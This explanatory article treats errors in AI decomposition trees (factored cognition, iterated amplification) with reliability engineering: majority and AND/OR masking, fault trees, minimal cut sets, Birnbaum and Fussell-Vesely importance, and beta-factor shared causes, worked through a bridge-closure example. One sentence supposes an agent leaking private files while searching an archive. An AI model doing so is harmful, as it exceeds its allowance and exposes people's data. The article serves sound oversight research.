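# Fatal, recoverable and inconsequential errors in decomposition trees

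## Decomposition trees, the all-or-nothing model and four kinds of error

A decomposition tree is a structure for answering a hard question in pieces. Someone splits the question into subquestions, keeps splitting any that are still too hard, answers the smallest ones directly, and combines the answers level by level to answer the original question. Each node is a question and its answer. The top node is the root, and its answer is the root answer. The answer at any other node is a subanswer. Nodes with nothing below them are leaves.

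Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people intend, took up such trees in the 2010s, and some software agents built on language models now produce them in ordinary use. A large tree has many places where something can go wrong, so the usual worry is that its root answer will hardly ever be right. Whether this worry is justified depends on how mistakes at individual nodes affect the root, which varies a good deal from one mistake to another.

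### Factored cognition and iterated amplification

Factored cognition is the general term for mechanisms that break thinking into many small, mostly independent tasks. *Factored Cognition*, a project page by the non-profit research group Ought, introduces the idea with a thought experiment. A person has 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question, and may delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of themselves, each of whom also has 15 minutes of subjective time. Ought calls this a one-step amplification of the person. If every copy has 100 copies of its own, and so on down, the result is a tree. It is an open question what such a tree could answer that the person at the top could not answer alone.

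In a talk from May 2018, Ought described how people could work in such a tree. Each question gets a workspace, where one user can take notes, reply or ask subquestions. A different user answers each subquestion in the same way, and a budget limits how large the tree grows. The workspaces are isolated except for the questions and answers that pass between them. This isolation keeps every step small and explicit, so that a machine can learn to imitate it. It also matters for safety, because if people endorse each step, a bad outcome can arise only through a sequence of endorsed steps. Ought considered this far from a guarantee of safety, but a better starting point than a system whose reasoning nobody supervises.

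*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) turned the tree into a training method called iterated amplification. It is meant for tasks such as designing a transit system, where a person can neither demonstrate the right answer nor reliably judge someone else's. A person receives a question, asks subquestions, lets copies of the current model answer them, and uses their answers to decide on a final one. The model then trains on the resulting pairs of questions and answers, improves slightly, and gives better subanswers in the next round. Each round splits questions by only one level, but the levels accumulate through training, and if all goes well the final model approximates an exponentially large team of copies of the person. Without the tree there would be no training signal, because only the combined answer is better than what the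 model can already produce alone.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) still lists iterated amplification among the proposed mechanisms for scalable oversight, the use of AI to extend human judgement to work that people cannot check unaided. Trees have also appeared in systems that were not designed for oversight. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) studies agents that hand subtasks to new instances of themselves, so that a run becomes a tree whose shape the model decides as it goes.

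Mistakes have very different effects on two trees in the 2018 paper. One of its toy tasks is to find where an element ends up after many applications of a permutation σ, a fixed reshuffling of up to 64 elements. To find the result of 2k applications, the procedure gets the result of k applications from one call, then uses a second call to apply σ another k times to that result. A permutation never sends two different elements to the same place, so a wrong value from the first call makes the final result wrong unless the second call also errs and happens to land on the right element. Christiano and colleagues found that accuracy dropped slightly with each extra level of recursion, because a right answer at one level needs several right answers at the level below. The other tree, a sketch of how one might compare two transit designs, has branches for usefulness, cost and risk, and its subanswers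 only have to be somewhat helpful. A forecast of maintenance costs can be off by a fair margin without changing which design comes out ahead.

### Must the town close the bridge?

The invented question of whether a town must close its bridge can show both sorts of behaviour. To answer it, someone needs to know the legal load limit, the strength of the bridge, and whether an earlier repair changed how the strength measurements should be read. The answer also includes what a new repair would cost.

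| Leaf | Subquestion | What a right verdict requires |
|---|---|---|
| a | What is the legal load limit? | The subanswer is right |
| b1, b2, b3 | How strong is the bridge? (three measurements) | At least two are right |
| c1, c2 | Where is the record of the past repair? (two archive searches) | At least one finds it |
| d | What would a new repair cost? | Nothing |

The combining step for strength goes by the value on which at least two measurements agree. One successful archive search is enough because anyone can check a record once it is in hand; an error at c1 or c2 means that the search missed it. The verdict is right exactly when

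a is right AND at least two of b1, b2, b3 are right AND at least one of c1, c2 is right.

Reliability engineers have names for these arrangements. NIST's *How can you evaluate reliability from the "bottom-up"*, a page in the US standards institute's statistics handbook, defines a series system as one that fails as soon as any component fails, a parallel system as one that can keep working after one or more components fail, and an r-out-of-n system as one that works as long as at least r of its n identical components work. The two searches are in parallel, the measurements form a two-out-of-three system, and both groups are in series with leaf a at the verdict.

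First suppose the split into subquestions is sound and the combining steps make no errors of their own. Each of the seven leaves is wrong 5% of the time.

### The all-or-nothing model

The simplest model of a tree's reliability ignores the arrangement altogether. Let N be the number of nodes that can go wrong. By the chain rule of probability, the chance that all of them are right is

P(node 1 right) × P(node 2 right, given node 1 right) × … × P(node N right, given all the others right).

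If errors are independent, the conditions make no difference and the product becomes p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N, where pᵢ is the plain probability that node i is right. If every node has the same error rate, it shrinks to p^N. And if a single wrong node always spoils the root, then the root answer is right only when every node is right, and the tree's reliability is

R = p^N.

For the bridge this gives 0.95^7, or 69.8%.

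Joint reliability falls exponentially with N. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that if each step is 99% reliable, joint reliability drops below one half by the 69th step. If each step is 95% reliable, it does so by the 14th. Applied to Ought's thought experiment, with copies that are right 99% of the time, the formula gives a reliability of about 37% for one layer of 100 assistants. A second layer brings the number of assistants to 10,100 and the reliability to less than one in 10^40. On these figures, deep factored cognition would be hopeless, which is a reason to examine where the formula comes from.

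The formula comes from hardware reliability. A military reliability handbook on the website of the US Navy's Naval Sea Systems Command (NAVSEA) credits the underlying theory to Eric Pieruschka, whose reasoning the German V-1 missile team used during the Second World War for what was probably the first reliability model. Engineers sometimes call the formula Lusser's law, after Robert Lusser, another pioneer of the field, but more often the formula for the reliability of a series system. It suits a chain of parts that must all work, but applying it to a tree of questions requires assuming that errors are independent, that every node has the same error rate, and that every error is fatal.

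Errors by language models are probably not independent. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) observes that when a model misreads a constraint early on, everything that depends on it tends to fail together. When a tree is made of copies of one model, a misconception in the shared weights could also cause errors at many nodes in the same run. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026), for example, uses a single set of weights at every node.

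Dependence between errors can make an all-right run more or less likely than the formula gives. If each node's overall error rate is held fixed, bunching the errors together raises that probability. All seven leaves of the bridge are right 95% of the time if they always fail together, and 65% of the time if no two ever fail in the same run. Independence gives 69.8%, near the bottom of that range. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) treats the formula as an upper bound, on the ground that an error which makes the next step harder can only reduce success. But a run that contains an error already doesn't count as all-right, so nothing that happens afterwards can lower the probability of an all-right run any further. Wang and colleagues more accurately call the formula only a baseline, and say that dependence can push joint correctness well above or below it.

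Even if the steps are not independent, a product of probabilities can still give a lower bound on the chance that the whole run is right. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, analyse runs in which each intermediate result is checked, retried if rejected and reused once it passes. They assume only that each step has some minimum probability of being right when all earlier steps are right. The product of these minimums is the lower bound, however the steps depend on one another.

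The assumption of equal error rates also fails, because some questions are harder than others. EleutherAI, an AI research group, had GPT-3, a language model from 2020, evaluate nested arithmetic expressions by writing out each step from the innermost bracket outward. Accuracy was 66% at one level of nesting, 39% at two and 17% at three. This decline was steeper than the formula predicts, since setting p to 66% gives 44% at two levels and 29% at three. EleutherAI suspected that the individual steps had become too complex for the model. The share of malformed responses also rose from 4.5% to 46%. Decomposition still helped, because GPT-3's accuracy was only 15%, 4.4% and 1.6% when it had to answer directly. In a branching version of the task, where each function is defined through several copies of the one before, accuracy fell from 22% to 5.7% to 0.9%, which was again well above the accuracy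 of direct answers. Compounding errors are therefore not a reason to avoid splitting a question if answering it directly is less accurate.

EleutherAI also stated the assumption that every error is fatal, listing among the major problems of factored cognition that "every step must be performed correctly" for the final result to hold. This is very nearly true of nested arithmetic, but it is too strong as a claim about factored cognition in general. Liu and colleagues allow that a run can reach the right answer through later repair even when some retained result was wrong, and many errors in the bridge tree need no repair at all.

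If errors in the leaves are independent, the probability that all seven are right is 69.8%. This understates the reliability of the verdict, because it counts a run as a failure even when only the repair cost is wrong, or when one measurement is off but the other two agree. Leaving out leaf d raises the figure to 0.95^6, or 73.5%, and the spare measurement and the spare search raise it further. How much further depends on which combinations of wrong leaves make the verdict wrong, which engineers use fault trees to work out.

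### Fatal, recoverable, inconsequential and degrading errors

A *fatal* error is a wrong subanswer that makes the root answer wrong, either alone or together with others. A wrong load limit at leaf a is fatal alone. If the strengths at b1 and b2 are both wrong, both errors count as fatal, even though correcting either one would have made the root answer correct.

An *inconsequential* error leaves the root answer unchanged without anyone correcting it. For example, if b1 is wrong but b2 and b3 are right, the majority vote in the combining step still gives the right answer, even if nobody notices the error.

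A *degrading* error makes the root answer worse but still acceptable. For example, if the repair estimate in leaf d is 20% too low, the council gets a poorer answer, but the verdict on closing the bridge doesn't change. Whether an error is degrading depends on what the root answer has to get right. If the council had asked whether it could afford to repair the bridge, the same error could have been fatal.

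A *recoverable* error would be fatal if left alone, but whoever carries out a later step can notice and correct it. Suppose the load limit at leaf a comes from a repealed regulation. If the person who drafts the verdict sees the regulation's date, they can look up the current regulation.

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, published in 2004 by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, draws related distinctions for computer systems. It defines a failure as a departure from correct service, an error as the part of a system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault as the cause of an error. In the bridge tree, a miscalibrated gauge is a fault, the wrong strength at b1 is an error, and a wrong verdict is a failure. Avižienis and colleagues stress that many errors never reach the part of the system that its users see, and they allow for degraded modes in which a system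 still delivers some of what its users need. All-or-nothing reliability does not account for such contained errors or for partial service.

The four classes concern only the root answer. An agent that leaks private files while searching the archive may still reach the right verdict, but as Wang and colleagues note, an unauthorized disclosure is a safety failure whatever the final answer.

An error's class depends on the run, so errors at the same node can fall into different classes. An error at b1 is usually harmless because two other measurements back it up. But if errors are independent, there is a 9.75% chance that at least one of those two is also wrong when b1 is, and the error at b1 then contributes to a wrong verdict. Similarly, an archive search that comes back empty matters only when the other search does too. Leaves a and d are exceptions, since an unrepaired error at a is always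 fatal and an error at d never changes the verdict.

A recoverable error is one that could be caught later, and it is recovered only if someone catches it. The outdated load limit is recoverable if the drafter could spot the date, but the reliability of the verdict depends on whether they do. If drafters catch half of such errors, the 5% error rate at leaf a becomes a 2.5% rate of uncaught errors. A calculation that treated every recoverable error as harmless would put that rate at zero.

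A system can encounter evidence of an error and still fail. Wang and colleagues used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs of six systems of cooperating language-model agents. In 72% of the runs, an observation or message contradicted the error before the failure occurred, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. Because the sample contains only failures, it cannot show how often agents repair their errors.

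## How the rule for combining subanswers stops or passes an error

An error is masked when the step that combines the subanswers gives the same output it would have given without the error. Whether this happens depends on the combining rule and the values of the other subanswers. Masking is easiest to follow at a single parent node, treated here as the root.

### AND, OR and majority

Suppose the parent question is whether all three spans of a bridge are sound, and each span has its own yes-or-no subquestion. The parent's answer is yes only if all three subanswers are yes, so the rule is an AND. (In the condition for a right verdict on the town's bridge, AND and OR joined statements about which subanswers were right. Here they join the subanswers themselves.)

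If two of the three spans are unsound, mistaking one of them for sound doesn't change the final answer, because the other still makes it no. If only one span is unsound, the same mistake produces a wrong yes. Mistaking a sound span for unsound is harmless in both cases, but it is fatal when all three spans are sound.

*Atom of Thoughts for Markov LLM Test-Time Scaling* (2025) reports a case in which a language model had to work out whether Cypress and Ajuga are both genera. The right answer was no, because cypress is a common name and the genus is Cupressus, but the model answered yes to both subquestions and therefore yes to the whole question. Ajuga is a genus, so the correct answer to that subquestion did not stop the error about Cypress from reaching the final answer.

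How often an AND fails depends heavily on how many of the true subanswers are no. If ten subquestions have independent error rates of 5% and all ten true answers are yes, the parent is right with probability 0.95^10, or 59.9%, as in the all-or-nothing model, and wrong with probability 40.1%. If exactly one true answer is no, the parent is wrong only when that subanswer changes to yes and the other nine stay yes, which has probability 0.05 × 0.95^9, or 3.2%. If two true answers are no, the probability of error is 0.17%.

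An OR works the opposite way from an AND. Suppose the question is whether any span is damaged. If two spans are damaged, missing one doesn't change the answer, but if only one is damaged, missing it produces a wrong "no". A false alarm is harmless when another span is damaged and fatal when none is.

The same asymmetry appears when the subanswers are lists. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) considers a designer who asks many copies of a model to list papers on a topic. The designer can take the union of the lists for breadth, or their intersection to remove invented and irrelevant references. For any one paper, the union is an OR and the intersection is an AND. The union therefore includes a paper that one copy overlooked if another copy listed it, but it also includes any paper that a single copy invented. The intersection removes a paper that only one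 copy invented, but it also loses any paper that a single copy overlooked.

Under a majority of three, a subanswer affects the result only if the other two disagree. When all three answer the same question, as the strength measurements in the bridge tree do, no single error can change the result. When the subquestions differ, a single error can be fatal. Suppose a project qualifies for a grant by meeting at least two of three criteria, and it meets exactly two. An error about either of those two is fatal if the other subanswers are correct. With independent error rates of 5%, the majority is wrong 0.7% of the time when the three true answers are the same, and 9.3% of the time when they split two to one.

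### Negation and cancelling errors

AND, OR and majority are all *monotone*, meaning that changing an input from no to yes can never change the output from yes to no (O'Donnell, 2021). Two errors can therefore cancel only if they go in opposite directions. For example, if an inspector passes the one unsound span and fails a sound one, the answer to "Are all the spans sound?" is still no, which is correct.

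Negation reverses the direction of an error, so a rule that contains it can let two errors of the same kind cancel. For example, the question might be whether two inspectors reached the same verdict. If both said yes, misreading one verdict makes the answer wrong, but misreading both leaves it right.

The general form of this is parity, where the output depends on whether the number of yes inputs is odd or even. The sign of a product works this way. One wrong sign among the factors always makes the product's sign wrong, and a second wrong sign corrects it.

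Parity passes on any lone error, but even numbers of errors cancel, so the output is wrong less often than the all-or-nothing model predicts. With ten inputs and independent error rates of 5%, the chance of at least one error is 40.1%. The output is wrong only if the number of errors is odd, which has a probability of (1 − 0.9^10)/2, or 32.6%. At this error rate, the chance of a wrong output never exceeds one half, however many inputs there are.

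### Sensitivity and influence

An input is *pivotal* if changing it alone would change the output. The *sensitivity* of a Boolean function at a given set of input values is the number of pivotal inputs there. *Enhanced Fast Boolean Matching based on Sensitivity Signatures Pruning* (2021) gives the sensitivity of a three-input AND as 0 when all inputs are no, 1 when exactly one is no, and 3 when all are yes. The table gives the sensitivity of four rules.

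| Yes inputs (out of three) | Ways this can happen | AND | OR | Majority | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The *influence* of a variable is the probability that it is pivotal when the inputs are random. *Influence of a Set of Variables on a Boolean Function* (2021) credits the idea to Ben-Or and Linial (1989). O'Donnell's definition treats each input as an independent fair coin toss.

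In a three-input AND, an input is pivotal when the other two are both yes, so its influence is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. In a three-input OR, an input is pivotal when the other two are both no, which also gives 1/4. Under three-input majority, an input is pivotal when the other two differ, which happens in two of their four combinations, so its influence is 1/2. Under parity, an input is always pivotal, so its influence is 1. The average sensitivity is the sum of all the inputs' influences, which is 3/4 for the AND.

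With n inputs, each input has an influence of 2^(1−n) under AND and OR. Under majority, its influence is the probability that the other n − 1 votes split evenly, which is roughly √(2/(πn)) (O'Donnell, 2012, *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, lecture notes). With eleven inputs, each input's influence is 24.6% under majority and 0.1% under AND.

On these figures, majority looks far worse than AND at stopping errors, although engineers use majority for that purpose. The difference arises because the inputs are fair coin tosses. Eleven tosses nearly always include several noes, so one wrong input leaves the AND unchanged, but they also often come close to a tie, where one wrong input can change the majority. *Boolean PCSPs through the lens of Fourier Analysis* (2026) cautions that fair random inputs are usually not enough to measure influence, because they seldom contain many more of one value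 than of the other.

Subanswers are often lopsided in this way. Suppose three people independently answer one question whose true answer is yes, and each is right 95% of the time. One person's influence is 90.25% under AND, 9.5% under majority and 0.25% under OR. If the true answer is no, the figures for AND and OR swap. A subanswer's influence in a tree should therefore be calculated with the other subanswers varying as they do in practice. Reliability engineers use a closely related measure for machine parts, called Birnbaum importance.

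A single figure for influence also doesn't show the direction of the change. Bourgain, Kahn and Kalai (2024), following Ben-Or and Linial, define influence toward one (yes) and toward zero (no) separately. For a chosen set of inputs, each measures how much more likely that output becomes if someone may set those inputs after seeing the rest. In a three-input AND with fair inputs, a person who controls two of the inputs can raise the chance of a yes by 3/8, from 1/8 to 1/2, but can raise the chance of a no by only 1/8, from 7/8 to 1.

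### Margins, choices and sums

When the subanswers are numbers, the size of an error matters as well. Suppose a bridge has to carry 18 tonnes of vehicles, 9 of equipment and 5 of snow, and the limit is 40. The total is 32, which leaves a margin of 8 tonnes. A single estimate that is 7 tonnes too high, or too low by any amount, is inconsequential because the total stays under the limit. Three estimates that are each 3 tonnes too high raise the total to 41 and change the verdict, although none of them would alone. If the true total were 39, an error of 2 tonnes could be fatal.

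AND, OR and majority are also threshold rules, as O'Donnell points out. Each compares the number of yes answers with a threshold, which is the number of inputs for AND, 1 for OR, and half the number of inputs for majority. The margin is then the number of votes to spare.

When inputs have different weights, an input with a large weight may have no influence. An exercise in O'Donnell's textbook uses weights of 31, 31, 28, 21, 2 and 2, and the output is yes when the yes inputs weigh more than 58 in total. Any two of the three heaviest inputs weigh more than 58, but any one of them plus all three lighter inputs weighs at most 56. The input with weight 21 therefore never changes the output, even though it has 18% of the total weight.

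Choosing the option with the highest score depends only on the differences between scores. If three designs deserve scores of 70, 62 and 45, the second design's score can be up to 7 points too high, and the third's up to 24, without changing the choice. The choice also stays the same if the best design is overrated, the others are underrated, or an error adds the same amount to every score, as a shared overestimate of passenger numbers might. When the top two scores are close, a small error can change the choice, but the design chosen by mistake is then only slightly worse than the best one.

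Sums and averages have no threshold that could absorb an error. An error of 10 in one term makes a sum wrong by 10 and an average of five terms wrong by 2, unless errors in other terms offset it. How much of the error reaches the root of a deep tree depends on how errors shrink or add up from level to level.

### A language model as the combining rule

In many decomposition systems, a language model reads the subanswers and writes the parent's answer. The model acts as a combining rule that nobody has written down, and it may ignore a subanswer or override it with what it learned in training.

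*Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning* (2025) used Llama 3 70B both to solve subproblems and to merge the solutions. Errors in subproblems often carried over into the parent problem. But the merging prompt could also let the model fix mistakes, and when a subproblem was visibly defective, the model tended to solve the parent problem directly. Its success then no longer depended on whether the subanswers were right, so correct subanswers could not help it much either.

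Some models come close to the opposite extreme, a rule that copies one input and ignores the rest. O'Donnell calls this rule a dictator. In *MemToC*, Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues (2026) asked small models factual questions, first without help and then with a right or wrong answer from a tool. When a model's own answer was right and the tool's was wrong, the four instruction-tuned models kept their own answer in 6.5% to 17.1% of cases. When the tool's answer was right and the model's was wrong, they followed the tool in 86.0% to 93.1% of cases.

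*When to Trust Tools?* (2026) reports an audit of more than 32,000 cases in which a model solved mathematics problems with the help of tools. When the model's reasoning conflicted with the tool's output, the model followed its own reasoning more than half the time. Such a model can stop an error in a subanswer from reaching the parent, but it can also reject a correct subanswer and so create an error at the parent.

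In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested a setup closer to a decomposition tree. They planted errors in reports from a sub-agent, a second model to which the main one delegates work. When 14 models summarised documents using a sub-agent's summaries, they repeated a false headline claim in 40.1% of cases on average (range 22.5% to 61.4%). When they answered questions about a long document using a sub-agent's report, the average was 94.7%.

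Larger errors are also less likely to get through here, whereas in a comparison with a limit they are more likely to. Yang and colleagues found that models adopted a plausible but wrong search result in 68.0% of cases and an unrelated one in only 12.6%. For calculations, the rate was 35.5% when the result was off by a factor of at most two and 24.5% when it was off by more. Models seem to stop some errors because they look wrong, so believable errors are the most likely to pass.

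A model that combines several attempts at one question doesn't simply count votes either. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) separates cases where most attempts were right from cases where only a minority were. By definition, a majority vote scores 100% on the first group and 0% on the second. A model acting as judge scored 89.6% and 6.7% on school mathematics problems, fairly close to a majority vote. On harder competition problems it scored 83.3% and 72.7%, so it usually gave the right answer even when most attempts were wrong.

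The combining model may also consider how each subanswer was produced. In an example from *Towards Direct Latent-Space Synthesis for Parallel Branches in LLM-Agent Workflows* (2026), the model discounted one agent's failed attempt to get a video transcript and accepted an answer that a web search and another agent's prior knowledge both supported. It might have reached a different conclusion if the same subanswers had been produced in other ways.

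One can learn such a rule only by measuring it, for instance by replacing a subanswer and running the combining step again. The result may hold only for one way of presenting the subanswers. Yang and colleagues compared six models and found that wrong calculation results ended up in the final answer in 40.2% of cases when they came from a tool call, but in 1.8% when the user supplied them, although the two set-ups also differed in whether the model had access to the tool. Varlamov and colleagues tried three wordings of the same instructions and found no ranking of their models that held under all three.

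## Fault trees and the smallest sets of errors that are fatal

Someone who knows the combining rule at every node of a decomposition tree can work out which combinations of errors make the root answer wrong. Engineers' standard method for problems of this kind is fault tree analysis, which starts from a particular failure and works backwards to the small events that could cause it.

H. A. Watson developed fault tree analysis at Bell Laboratories in 1962, while studying the launch control system of the US Air Force's Minuteman nuclear missile. Three fault trees covered the whole missile, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981). The first large-scale application was a 1975 study for the same commission, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026). NASA took longer to adopt such methods. An early calculation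 for the Apollo programme gave an unacceptably low chance of a successful mission, which discouraged NASA from quantifying such risks until after the Challenger accident in 1986 (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, 2002).

### From a condition for success to a fault tree

The *top event* is the failure under study, here a wrong verdict on whether to close the town's bridge. The *basic events* are the causes that the analyst does not break down further, in this case the errors at the seven leaves. *Gates* connect the basic events to the top event. An OR gate's output occurs if at least one of its inputs occurs, and an AND gate's output occurs only if all of them do.

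The condition for a right verdict joins three parts with AND: the load limit, the strength and the repair record. The verdict is wrong as soon as any one of them fails, so the AND of correct subanswers becomes an OR of failures. The reverse happens inside the archive branch. One successful search is enough, so the branch fails only if the first search AND the second both fail. These swaps are De Morgan's laws, a basic rule of logic. If a, b1 and the other letters now stand for errors at those leaves, the result is

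verdict wrong = a OR (at least two of b1, b2, b3) OR (c1 AND c2).

The middle part keeps its form, because if fewer than two of three measurements are right, at least two are wrong.

One could also do the whole analysis in terms of success, but Vesely and colleagues prefer failure, partly because people agree on it more easily. For example, people may disagree about whether a new aircraft is a success but still agree that a crash is a failure. They also stress that a fault tree covers only the causes of its own top event. An error in the repair cost at leaf d does not belong in the tree for the closure verdict, but it would be a basic event if the top event were "the council sets aside too little money".

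### Cut sets and how to find them

A *cut set* is a set of basic events that together cause the top event. It is *minimal* if no smaller set inside it also causes the top event. Errors at a and d together make the verdict wrong, but the error at a does so alone, so {a, d} is a cut set and {a} is a minimal one.

Programs can find the minimal cut sets by expanding the tree from the top down. MOCUS, a program from 1972, starts with the top event and replaces each gate with its inputs until only basic events remain. The inputs of an OR gate go into separate sets, because any one of them is enough. The inputs of an AND gate go into the same set, because all of them must occur. The expansion for the bridge runs as follows.

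| Step | Sets after the step |
|---|---|
| Start with the top event | {verdict wrong} |
| Replace the verdict (OR) | {a}, {strength wrong}, {record missing} |
| Replace the strength (OR of three pairs) | {a}, {b1 and b2}, {b1 and b3}, {b2 and b3}, {record missing} |
| Replace the pairs (AND) | {a}, {b1, b2}, {b1, b3}, {b2, b3}, {record missing} |
| Replace the record (AND) | {a}, {b1, b2}, {b1, b3}, {b2, b3}, {c1, c2} |

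The algorithm's last step deletes every set that contains another. None does here, so these five are the minimal cut sets. Leaf d is in none of them. *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026) calls such an event irrelevant because it can never change whether the top event happens.

Leaf a is a minimal cut set by itself, so it is an *essential node*, which engineers call a single point of failure. Vesely and colleagues use this idea to check designs. A system meets the requirement that no single component can make it fail exactly when it has no minimal cut set of size one. The bridge tree does not meet this requirement. In the all-or-nothing model, every node is a minimal cut set of size one.

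Deleting the larger sets matters when one event feeds several branches. Suppose both archive searches rely on a registration number that someone looked up beforehand, and let n be an error in that number. The record is then missing if (c1 OR n) AND (c2 OR n). Expanding this gives {c1, c2}, {c1, n}, {n, c2} and {n}. The second and third sets contain {n}, so we delete them, leaving {c1, c2} and {n}. The registration number is a single point of failure, even though it sits below an AND gate that seems to offer protection.

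Multiplying probabilities gate by gate would miss this. If each of the three errors has a probability of 5%, each search fails 9.75% of the time, and treating the searches as independent gives a 0.95% chance that both fail, when the true figure is 5.2%. Stamatelatos and colleagues warn against giving one event two names in a tree, because the calculation would then count one failure as two.

Large trees can have too many minimal cut sets to list. Vesely and colleagues mention a tree with 299 basic events and more than 64 million cut sets. Analysts often keep only the smallest sets, which is reasonable when components rarely fail. If each component fails once in a thousand times, a given pair fails together once in a million and a given triple once in a billion. Subanswers from people or language models may be wrong much more often. At an error rate of 5%, twenty pairs contribute about as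 much to the risk of failure as one essential node, so ignoring the larger sets is riskier.

### The reliability of the verdict

The three parts of the bridge tree share no leaves, so if errors are independent, the parts' reliabilities multiply. Each leaf again has a 5% error rate.

- The load limit is right with probability 0.95.
- At least two of three measurements are right with probability 0.95³ + 3 × 0.95² × 0.05 = 0.99275.
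- At least one of two searches finds the record with probability 1 − 0.05² = 0.9975.

The verdict is therefore right with probability 0.95 × 0.99275 × 0.9975, or 94.1%, compared with 69.8% under the all-or-nothing model. Ignoring the repair cost raises the 69.8% to 73.5%. Allowing one measurement to be wrong then raises it to 85.1%, and allowing one search to fail raises it to 94.1%.

The exact probability of a wrong verdict is 5.92%. A quicker way to estimate it is to add up the probabilities of the minimal cut sets. The load limit contributes 5% and each of the four pairs 0.25%, for a total of 6.0%. This is slightly too high because it counts a run twice if two cut sets occur in it. As a check, one can subtract, for every two cut sets, the probability that both occur. This gives 5.91%, which is slightly too low.

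Engineers call the sum the *rare event approximation*. Vesely and colleagues say it is within about 10% of the true value when the system's failure probability is below 0.1, and Stamatelatos and colleagues recommend a more exact method when the sum is above 0.1. If every leaf of the bridge were wrong half the time, the sum would be 150%, but the true probability of a wrong verdict would be 81%. In a large tree, the approximation can be inaccurate even when each node is rarely wrong. With 100 essential nodes that are each wrong 1% of the time, the sum is 100% and the true probability is 63.4%.

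### Which leaf matters most

*Birnbaum importance* is the probability of the top event if a given basic event is certain to occur, minus its probability if that event is certain not to occur. The verdict is always wrong if the load limit (leaf a) is wrong, and wrong 1.0% of the time if the load limit is right, because of errors at the other leaves. The importance of leaf a is therefore 0.99. An error at b1 matters only if exactly one of the other two measurements is wrong and nothing else makes the verdict wrong, so its importance is 0.095 × 0.95 × 0.9975, or 0.09. Birnbaum importance thus measures how much a subanswer influences whether the verdict is right, given the actual error rates of the other leaves.

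An event's *Fussell-Vesely importance* is the share of the failure probability that comes from cut sets containing it. Leaf a accounts for 5 of the 6 percentage points in the sum above, or 83%. Each measurement belongs to two pairs, which together contribute half a point.

| Leaf | Birnbaum importance | Fussell-Vesely importance |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.99 | 83% |
| b1, b2, b3 (each) | 0.09 | 8.3% |
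| c1, c2 (each) | 0.05 | 4.2% |
| d | 0 | 0% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because each pair counts towards both of its members.

Birnbaum importance measures how much improving a subanswer improves the root. Lowering the error rate at a by one percentage point lowers the verdict's failure rate by 0.99 points, while the same improvement at b1 lowers it by 0.09. Unlike Birnbaum importance, Fussell-Vesely importance also accounts for how often the leaf is wrong, so it is more useful for finding the probable cause of a failure.

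Birnbaum and Fussell-Vesely importance can rank different leaves highest. Suppose a lawyer checks the load limit, which reduces its error rate to 0.1%. The Birnbaum importance of a stays at 0.99, so the town should still be careful about anything that could make that subanswer less reliable. But its Fussell-Vesely importance falls to 9%, and that of each measurement rises to 45%, so if the verdict turns out to be wrong, the town should check the measurements first.

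Such figures can also guide spending. Suppose the town can pay for two more subanswers in the original tree. Looking up the load limit twice more and taking the majority answer would cut the verdict's failure rate from 5.9% to 1.7%, while two more strength measurements would cut it only to 5.3%. Other trees also depend heavily on a few leaves. In many past analyses, according to Stamatelatos and colleagues, less than 20% of the basic events contributed more than 90% of the failure probability.

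### Errors with a shared cause

These calculations assume that errors at different leaves are independent. Vesely and colleagues give the example of an operator who miscalibrates every sensor in a plant. The equivalent for the bridge would be taking all three measurements with one faulty gauge. A shared cause makes the top event happen by itself only if it triggers every event in some minimal cut set. A cause that produces errors at both c1 and c2 is fatal, but one that produces errors at b1 and c1 leaves the verdict right as long as the other leaves are right.

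Even a rare shared cause of failure can undo most of the benefit of spare parts. Stamatelatos and colleagues consider three parts that each fail once in a thousand times, in a system that fails only if all three do. If the parts failed independently, the system would fail once in a billion times. If 1% of each part's failures come from a cause that disables all three, the system fails about once in 100,000 times, which is 10,000 times as often.

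The usual way to put this into a fault tree is the *beta-factor model*. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) credits it to Fleming and describes it as still the default in standards such as IEC 61508. The model divides each component's failures into independent ones and a fraction β, the beta factor, that affect the whole group at once.

Take the two archive searches, each with an error rate of 5%, and suppose that β is 10%. A shared cause then defeats both searches in 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5%, of runs. In the remaining 99.5%, each search fails independently with probability (0.05 − 0.005)/0.995, or 4.52%, which keeps its overall error rate at 5%. The probability that both fail is

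0.005 + 0.995 × 0.0452² = 0.70%,

nearly three times the 0.25% for independent searches. In the fault tree, the shared cause appears as a new basic event that is a minimal cut set by itself.

More searches help very little after that. With a third search, the probability that all of them fail drops to 0.51%, and no number of further searches can bring it below 0.5%. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, apply the same reasoning to AI auditors that share a model or other components with the system they audit. Adding more such auditors cannot reduce the chance that a fault escapes all of them below the probability of a shared miss.

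If β is 10% for the measurements as well, the verdict's failure rate rises only modestly, from 5.9% to 6.7%, because most failures still come from the load limit. In the improved design with three independent lookups of that limit, a β of 10% in all three groups raises the rate from 1.7% to 2.9%. Shared causes therefore have a larger relative effect once the single points of failure are gone.

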